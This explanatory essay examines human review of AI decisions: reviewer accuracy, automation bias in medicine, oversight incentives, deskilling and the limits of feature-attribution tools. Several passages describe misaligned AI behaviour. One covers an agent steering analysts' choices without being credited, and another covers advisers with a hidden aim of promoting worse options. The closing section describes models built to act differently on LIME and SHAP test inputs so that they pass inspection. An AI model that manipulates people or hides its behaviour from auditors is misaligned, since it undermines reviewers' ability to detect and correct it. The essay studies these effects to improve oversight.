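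The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, so the trial was less able to detect an effect on recommendations. The analytical choices also affected the recommendation indirectly, because they changed the estimate that analysts compared with the board's target. In an unplanned analysis, the four assigned leanings alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

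A loan officer could lose control of a decision to an agent that prepares the applicant's file. Suppose a self-employed applicant earned $30,000, $42,000 and $60,000 in the past three years and owes $20,000 a year in repayments. If the agent uses the latest year's income, repayments are 33% of income, which is within the bank's 40% limit. If it uses the three-year average of $44,000, they are 45%, which is over the limit. Both methods are defensible. The officer may review the finished file carefully without noticing that the agent's choice of method largely determined the outcome.

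When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may not have been hiding the agent's influence, since someone asked why she chose a method will naturally talk about the method. The analysts also remembered most of their choices accurately. But a manager who read their answers would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed.

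People were already bad at reporting what influenced their judgement before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the agents largely denied being influenced, whereas the students admitted it.

### Persuasion or deference

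The trial does not show whether the agent convinced the analysts or they simply went along with it, as Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge. Being persuaded would not have been a mistake, because both options were reasonable and the agent made an honest case for one of them. A confident colleague might have had a similar effect.

Some details suggest that many analysts just went along with the agent. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Even analysts who already had a view switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

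Working with the agent had large benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who trusted the agent's code was usually right, and she might understandably extend that trust to matters of judgement.

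The trial has several limits:

- The researchers told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less insistently.
- There was one task, with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming.
- Almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, although experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.
- The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

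Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the stakes were fairly low and the task had little to do with anyone's values. She suspects people are harder to sway on matters they care about. A child-protection worker deciding whether to visit a family might well resist a recommendation more than an analyst choosing how to weight farms.

The first limit matters less than it seems, because ordinary agents have preferences too. When the researchers gave an agent no assigned leaning, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, coin flips spread the influence evenly between the options. But if a hundred banks used the same agent, its preferences could push them all the same way, and their agreement would look like a hundred independent judgements.

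Advice can also sway people towards options that are plainly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment in which 233 people rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. They raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold, yet more than three-quarters of participants called those advisers helpful. The participants were members of the public and these advisers deliberately misled them, so the result is weak evidence of how trained staff respond to an honest model's mistakes. It does show that asking reviewers whether advice was useful is a poor way to measure its effect on their decisions.

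Skill may help in some settings. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they finished less of the test. The solutions in that study could be wrong, so experts had errors to detect. In Anthropic's trial there was no error to find. Planted mistakes would not reveal this kind of influence, because it can occur without an error.

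### What a record could show

The ICO wants organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. A signature is weak evidence of involvement, and the officer's written reasons may paraphrase reasons the model generated.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers depart from, is hard to interpret, though it looks more objective. As with VioGén in Spain, a low rate may only mean that the model is usually right, and a higher rate isn't strong evidence of good review either. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 scores wrong and two officers each override 50. One overrides only wrong scores and halves the number of errors. The other picks files at random, corrects about five errors and creates about 45 new ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, so if a regulator set a minimum rate, a bank could meet it with officers who add more errors than they correct.

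A better record would include the officer's view before she sees the model's recommendation. Suppose she studies 1,000 files this way, writing down "approve" or "decline" for each. Her answer matches the model's recommendation in 850. Of the other 150, she changes her mind in 120 and keeps her view in 30. Her override rate is only 3%, but the final decision matches her initial view in 88% of cases.

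The 120 cases in which the reviewer changed her mind are the ones to examine, using Buijsman's condition. She has used the model's advice if she can justify the change without referring to the model, but if she can point only to the low score, the model has in effect made the decision.

This procedure is slow because the officer has to study every file in full, and the bank may have bought the model to save that work. It would also be easy to fake. An officer in a hurry could enter "decline" for anyone with a missed payment and wait for the score. But the bank could check whether her first answers made sense, which it can't do if she never gives any.

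Records can disprove human involvement more easily than they can prove it. An officer with 300 files and an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If the log shows that she closed a 40-page file after nine seconds, she did not read it, but if she kept it open for ten minutes, she may have read it or been away from her desk. A note of her call to the applicant's previous bank is stronger evidence, because the model could not have supplied it. A missing note proves little, because many files don't need a call.

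A bank could also randomize the recommendations its officers see. It can't do this with real applicants, but it could take closed files, show "decline" to a random half of its officers and "approve" to the rest, and compare their decisions. Suppose 80% refuse an applicant when the screen shows "decline" and 20% when it shows "approve". The recommendation then changes the refusal rate by 60 percentage points. Calling the model an adviser would be misleading if the difference were close to 100 points, while a difference close to zero would mean the bank was paying for advice that officers didn't use.

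Such a test measures officers as a group, so it cannot show who decided one applicant's case. A court could still use it to assess the bank's general claim that its officers decide. The test could also help show when officers rely on a model heavily enough to trigger the EDPS's presumption of automation.

There is no natural cut-off between 0 and 100 points at which advice becomes a decision, and a large effect is not always bad. If the model is right far more often than the officers, they should usually follow it. The bank would want the recommendation to influence officers a lot when it is right and very little when it is wrong, but a single figure for influence does not separate these cases.

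## Whether reviewers catch the errors of a model they cannot inspect

Whether a reviewer improves on a model depends on her catch rate (the share of the model's wrong outputs that she changes) and her false override rate (the share of its right outputs that she changes). Arguments for human review usually concern the catch rate. The false override rate can matter more, because a good model produces far more right outputs than wrong ones, which gives her many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

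### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and a share e of its answers are wrong. If a reviewer has a catch rate of c and a false override rate of f, the share of wrong decisions after her review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The left-hand term covers the model's errors that she misses, and the right-hand term covers the errors she adds. Review reduces the total only if:

c/f > (1 − e)/e

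The model in the earlier example gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors. If she also overrides 3% of its correct answers, the total rises to 58.5 errors on average. If she overrides only 1%, it falls to 39.5. She reduces the total only if the ratio of her catch rate (c) to her false override rate (f) exceeds 19. That ratio is about 13 at the 3% rate and 40 at the 1% rate.

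| Model's error rate | c/f must exceed | Break-even false override rate for a reviewer who catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.04% |

According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Zhong (2025) uses the same ratio, errors corrected to errors introduced, to work out who should go last in a chain of decision-makers. Whoever has the highest ratio should go last, and the paper expected that this would usually be a person.

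The formula also shows why an independent opinion is not enough. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital tool that gets 90% of diagnoses right and doctors who get 80% right. If a doctor always follows her own judgment on yes-or-no questions, and is as accurate on the cases the tool gets wrong as on the others, she catches 80% of its errors but changes 20% of its right answers. That is a ratio of 4, and it must exceed 9 for her to improve on the tool's accuracy. A reviewer who works this way helps only if she is more accurate than the model. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only by overriding it selectively, for instance only when she has information that the model lacks.

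This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If leaving a model's error in place does ten times as much harm as wrongly changing a right answer, the ratio the reviewer needs in the 1,000 cases falls from 19 to 1.9, and the reviewer who raised the number of errors to 58.5 becomes worth having. The English dermatologists who checked the skin cancer system DERM's proposed discharges called in 80 patients and found four cancers. Leaving aside the dermatologists' time and the biopsies, the review was worthwhile if missing one cancer is worse than 19 visits that find none.

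A reviewer may weigh the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm differently from her employer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist's choice as a weighing of these two harms. If she thinks a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should recommend follow-up once the odds of disease pass 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Some overrides of the model that turn out to be wrong are therefore sensible precautions.

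### A heart-sound model that gradually failed

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system's answer for each. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had edited its answers so that nine were right in the first block of ten, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

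Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system alone, which was right 90% of the time, so they must have rejected more than 9% of its right answers. In the last block all of the system's answers were wrong, and participants caught 58% of these errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

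Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the system's, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing. This did not make them more willing to reject bad advice, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, those who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer immediately. The first answers of the group that answered first stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so many of them had reached the right answer and then given it up.

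These participants also became less confident in their first answers as the system got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves when they disagreed with a supposedly excellent system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed.

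The failure in the experiment was more severe than most real ones. The system broke down within 40 cases, always in the same order. Almost half the participants had no professional experience, though experience did not affect the results. A doctor at a bedside could also consider the patient's symptoms. But a real fault might be much harder to spot, for example if it affected only one age group.

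Doctors have missed such a fault in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before any independent evaluation. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could see the overall pattern. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor outputs across many patients, are better placed to detect such failures.

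### Accepting wrong advice

The best-known earlier experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Sánchez recounts that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
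| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of any system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers, so a hospital cannot use the figures to estimate how many errors its own radiologists would miss.

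Reviewers can also be misled when a model fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

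None of this shows that people trust machines more than they trust each other. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether they do in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a study of 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI grader. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 when four were correct and 2 when only one was. The teachers then gave their own mark.

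When the suggested mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label. When the suggested 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

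Teachers generally corrected the marks poorly, and this mattered more than where the marks came from. They could have worked out the fair mark by counting to five, yet on average they closed only about half of the three-point gap when the mark was too low and less than 40% of it when the mark was too high. Some may not have tried hard, because their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and some may have disagreed that the fair mark was simply twice the number of right answers. The AI label seemed to have a stronger effect on younger teachers and those confident with technology, but the estimates for different groups overlap too much to be sure.

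### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also fail by disagreeing with a model that is right. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, on people working with AI. According to In-Mind's summary of this and related research, people working with AI rarely did better than the AI alone. Where the AI was better than the people, working together sometimes led to slightly better decisions than people made alone, but those decisions tended to be less accurate than the AI's own.

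Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because many of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test.

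The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. They did take the estimates into account, since the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. The advice improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

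Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they were reading. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by four. The radiologist should then put the odds at 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If the AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information. If she multiplies by four again because of it, she gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, which is too high.

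They conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who has seen the AI's estimate. This advice reflects how radiologists use AI now. A radiologist who correctly combined the estimate with their own judgment would outperform the AI, so better training might change the conclusion, as might a different model. In Wharton Human AI Research's discussion, Alex Moehring, who worked on the study, suggests that a slightly weaker AI trained on information the radiologist isn't already using could be more helpful.

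People may also stop using the information that makes them worth consulting. In another experiment with radiologists, *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, clinical history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most informative. When they were also shown AI estimates, the pattern reversed. Some loss of benefit from the history is rational, because a radiologist with a more precise reading of the image needs it less, but the actual loss was about 2.6 times what that would justify. The radiologists worked as hard as before but paid less attention to the history. This is a problem for the view that a model should advise and a person should decide, because that view relies on the person contributing what the model lacks.

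Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, found that cardiologists rejected about 16% of an AI's correct flags. Five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half from patients with a severely narrowed heart valve. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists identified 79% of them on their own and 84% with the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had some reason to doubt the AI, which also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases. They finished each scan about 24% faster with its help. The researchers had developed the AI themselves, and five readers are too few to represent cardiologists in general.

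Different professions may reject good advice for different reasons. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Moehring, describes an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own knowledge, whereas the radiologists judged their own skill about right but underrated the AI.

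### Training and traffic lights

Hospitals might try training reviewers, since judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

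Physicians shown the planted errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91%. The errors misled physicians despite their training. The training may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison.

The trial's title calls the effect automation bias, but that label may be wrong. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. That suggests a general weakness in how doctors take advice, although the Greek teachers did treat harsh marks from an AI differently. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the difference between its two groups combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the lost benefit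 of right ones. The physicians who received errors may have done no worse than they would have alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the team that ran the earlier trial, tested a way to reduce the effect. The team gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each suggestion, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from the assessments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

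This is encouraging, but the traffic light did part of the checking for the physicians, so the trial is weak evidence that a reminder alone makes people more careful. The light also works only if the other models recognise the error. They may be good at spotting mistakes that researchers planted, but mistakes that arise naturally could be harder to spot because the models may share them. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that errors may be more correlated between AI systems than between people, and if all the models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

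### Where people did catch errors or gain from advice

Some reviewers catch far more errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught about three-quarters of the false reports, but patients still received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

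The largest gains from combining people and AI come from screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support did 44% less reading work than in standard double reading and found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths on the screen and in 40.4% without it. Both trials show that AI improved the doctors' work, but neither let the AI decide alone, so they don't show whether the doctors with AI did better than the AI would have by itself.

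Doctors have gained less from AI when diagnosing written cases. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a negligible difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez argues that a doctor can quickly inspect a spot marked on a screen, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial he reviewed tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results. A sergeant who has to reread every witness statement to check a summary faces a similar difficulty.

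Later trials of language models have had somewhat more favorable results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and others suggesting larger benefits when physicians have training or work through the case with the model. Doctors in real clinics may also copy from models less than experiments suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who hadn't, and could barely tell them apart. This suggests that the doctors copied little from the chatbot, but it is little evidence of whether they would have noticed a serious error.

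In the successful cases, people could easily check an output against evidence they could see for themselves. The clinicians had the electrocardiogram, the endoscopists had the marked spot on the screen, and the call screeners in Allegheny County could open records that still held the correct facts. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording that the system had supposedly judged, and when they disagreed with the system's output, they had no quick way to find out whether it was right.

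Reviewers need some indication of which outputs to doubt, as well as evidence to check them against. The Greek teachers had every answer marked for them and still left large errors, and radiologists who could read the clinical history used it less once they saw the AI's estimate. In Pakistan, the traffic light showed physicians which outputs to doubt.

The model's accuracy matters too. The heart-sound participants did better than the system when it was right 60% or 50% of the time, and worse when it was right 90% of the time. Even when they beat the system, they would have done better still without it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: people with the system should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people without it. An institution should say in advance which standard it will use, because a reviewer can meet one and fail the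 other.

### Why rare errors make checking expensive

Gérard Cachon, working with his Wharton School colleague Hamsa Bastani, argues that reviewers have less reason to check when errors are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the resulting rise in the cost of vigilance the human-AI contracting paradox.

In a simplified example, a bank pays a loan officer a bonus for every correct decision, and checking a file properly takes effort she values at $2. The model is wrong in 5% of cases, and she catches 40% of its errors if she checks. Ignoring false overrides, checking raises her chance of a correct decision from 95% to 97%. The bonus must be at least $100 for that gain to be worth her effort, and the bank has to pay it on 97 of every 100 files, including the 95 she would have got right by accepting the model's score. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, checking adds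 only 0.4 percentage points, and the bonus has to rise to $500.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) notes that the problem arises under certain payment schemes. If the bank in the example paid only for errors caught, the bonus would still have to be $100, but the bank would pay it on two files in 100, an average of $2 per file. The bank would have to know which overrides were right. It may never learn this about a refused applicant, but it knows the right answer for files where it planted the error itself.

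Money may also be less effective than the theory assumes. Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied whether radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the bonus made no significant difference to the results. Effort also depends on what reviewers believe about the model. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what happens when workers misjudge a model's ability and adjust their effort to match. An officer who believes a model is 96% accurate has little reason to check it, even if its accuracy has since fallen to 60%.

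Wharton says a firm might rationally delay using the better model, let the model decide alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable model that keeps people alert. A more attractive option is a model that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, because reviewers can then concentrate on the tasks it does poorly.

Hospital records are consistent with declining vigilance but do not prove it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped looking as hard. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month, while the time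 per scan and patients' death rates did not change.

Some of the radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted almost all of them. Even with later scans, it is hard to tell who was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that when radiologists diagnosed a clot the AI had not flagged, radiologists and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

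### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on a model for long enough may get worse at the work she is supposed to check. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which is also the only direct evidence Sánchez's search found. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for routine use. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

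A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study was not a randomised trial and cannot distinguish between several explanations. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have been different after its introduction. The doctors may have lost skill, although three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. They may also have become less attentive when the marks they were used to were missing from the screen, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

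*The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a theory of why better models might make the problem worse. In its basic version, reviewers gain skill when they fully work through a case that the model gets wrong, and lose skill whenever they let the model decide. Suppose the gain from one such case equals the loss from one case left to the model. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases, a reviewer has to work through 83% of cases herself to keep her skill (1 ÷ 1.2). If it is wrong in 5%, she has to work through 95% (1 ÷ 1.05) and can leave only 5% to the model.

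Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the model gets right. That seems too pessimistic, since medical students learn a lot from healthy patients. If people learn half as much from checking a right output as from dealing with a wrong one, the share for the 5% model falls from 95% to 66%. The paper shows that its paradox holds as long as people learn less from right outputs than from wrong ones, but the theory cannot be used to determine how large the effect is in a real hospital.

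Schlicker and colleagues think that asking doctors to judge first might preserve their skills, even though it did not help them catch errors. In the Wharton discussion, Prasanna Tambe suggests occasionally taking the AI away to keep people in practice. But if the 685-patient colonoscopy trial is a good guide, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 100 patients during those sessions.

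## What interpretability tools can show a reviewer, a court or the person affected

Interpretability tools are meant to show a reviewer why a model produced each output, which might help her catch more of its errors. Courts and refused applicants would like to see this too, but they often also want to know whether the output was right and who is responsible for it. Suppose a bank's network gives an applicant a low score because his file shows a missed payment, which was actually his previous bank's mistake. A good tool could show why the score was low, but not that it was wrong, because the evidence for that is in a letter that wasn't part of the model's input. The tool also couldn't settle who is responsible, which depends on who recorded the payment, who chose the model and who could have stopped the refusal.

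An explanation can still help indirectly with these other questions. If the loan officer knows that the missed payment lowered the score most, she knows which entry to check first. But even an accurate explanation can't, alone, tell her whether the score is right.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

The most common tools for tabular data use feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit or blame for an output. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how two popular ones work. LIME makes many altered copies of an applicant's file and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real file most heavily, and presents the weights as the explanation. It needs no access to the model's inner workings. The weighted sum approximates the model only for files similar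 to this applicant's, and even there it can't capture nonlinear effects.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, a paper on software for computing it, give the formula for feature j:

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains the formula more simply as the average change in expected output when j is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

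Calculating v(S) is difficult because a model usually can't run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill them in. There are two standard ways to do this. The marginal method draws the missing values from the whole population, while the conditional method draws them only from people who match the known features.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with an example. A model outputs the value of feature 1 and does not use feature 2. In the data, the two features are always equal, and the values 0 and 1 are equally likely. The case to explain is (1, 1). The model's output is 1 and its average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two features is 1/2.

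| Features known | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two possible orders, so each change has a weight of 1/2. The marginal method gives:

- φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½
- φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

The conditional method gives:

- φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼
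- φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

The methods differ only when feature 2 is known and feature 1 is not. Under the conditional method, knowing that feature 2 is 1 implies that feature 1 is also 1, so the method credits feature 2 for information the model took from feature 1.

Suppose feature 1 records whether an applicant works as a midwife, feature 2 records whether the applicant is a woman, and the two always coincide in this bank's data. If a lawyer asks whether the applicant's sex mattered, the two methods give different answers, though neither calculation contains a mistake. The marginal method gives sex no credit because changing the entry for sex would not change the score. The conditional method gives it half the credit because knowing someone's sex would be enough to predict the score.

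Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal method because they want to know what would happen if someone changed an input, and changing an input that the model never reads has no effect. Jullum and colleagues prefer the conditional method. They object that the marginal method runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a male midwife at this bank, and that the model's output for these has little practical meaning. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both methods, including that the conditional one needs a further model of how the features relate to each other, which can also be wrong. I expect no technical fix to end this dispute, because the two sides want to know different things.

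In practice, the software usually determines which method is used. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with the conditional method, but their procedure for computing it uses the marginal one. According to Jullum and colleagues, nearly all packages also use the marginal method. A loan officer reading a SHAP chart has probably never heard of the distinction. The values in the chart are also likely to be estimates. An exact calculation for the bank's 200 inputs would cover 2^200 sets of features, a number with 61 digits, so the software samples some of them.

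### Why credit is a poor guide to what to change

Attributions depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. The earlier scorecard starts at 500, takes off 80 points for a missed payment and 50 for heavy debts, and has a pass mark of 450. If a quarter of applicants have one missed payment, the rest have none, and half have heavy debts, the average score is 455. An applicant with both problems scores 370, which is 85 below average. The Shapley method assigns 60 of those points to the missed payment and 25 to the debts.

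If the bank instead compares him with applicants who all have one missed payment, the chart will attribute none of the refusal to the missed payment, even though he would have scored 450 and got the loan without it. The chart could also mislead him. It lists his debts among the reasons, so he might pay them down, reach 420 and be refused again.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this weakness is general. The theorem covers methods with two properties. The credits must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and when a model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's credit must depend only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for neural networks.

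Suppose a model has only one input, an applicant's income. The credit assigned to income is the model's output minus the average output. If the model gives the applicant a 60% chance of repaying and the average is also 60%, his income gets zero credit, even if the model's estimate rises or falls steeply with income at that point.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone can always construct two models that give an input the same credit, even though raising the input raises one model's output and lowers the other's. A person who sees only the credit cannot tell which model she has. No rule she uses to decide can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 100%, the total for a coin flip.

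This worst-case result shows that there is no guarantee, but SHAP might still do well on the models people actually train. So the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output responded much to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and some simpler methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing.

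Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that used near-zero Shapley values to conclude that some eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's survival results. Their theorem shows that the values didn't justify this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

They propose testing the model directly. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the bank can rerun his file with 20 different incomes and compare the scores.

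To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for a change that would reverse the decision, such as "approved if income were $4,000 higher". The bank can check this claim with a single run of the model, which makes it much more dependable than a score for how much each input contributed to the decision.

Counterfactuals also leave things out. Rudin objects that they can omit changes that might be easier for an applicant to make. They usually change one entry and hold the rest fixed, although someone who earns more may also have a new employer and larger deposits. The bank may have retrained the model by the time the applicant applies again. "Approved if there were no missed payment" is also true whether or not he actually missed one, but this is a lesser problem because he can see which entry to dispute.

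### Models built to pass inspection

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can rig the results of both LIME and SHAP. The tools test a model on artificial files, many of which look unlike any real person's, such as one for a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A developer can therefore build a model that treats real applicants one way and the artificial files another, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests.

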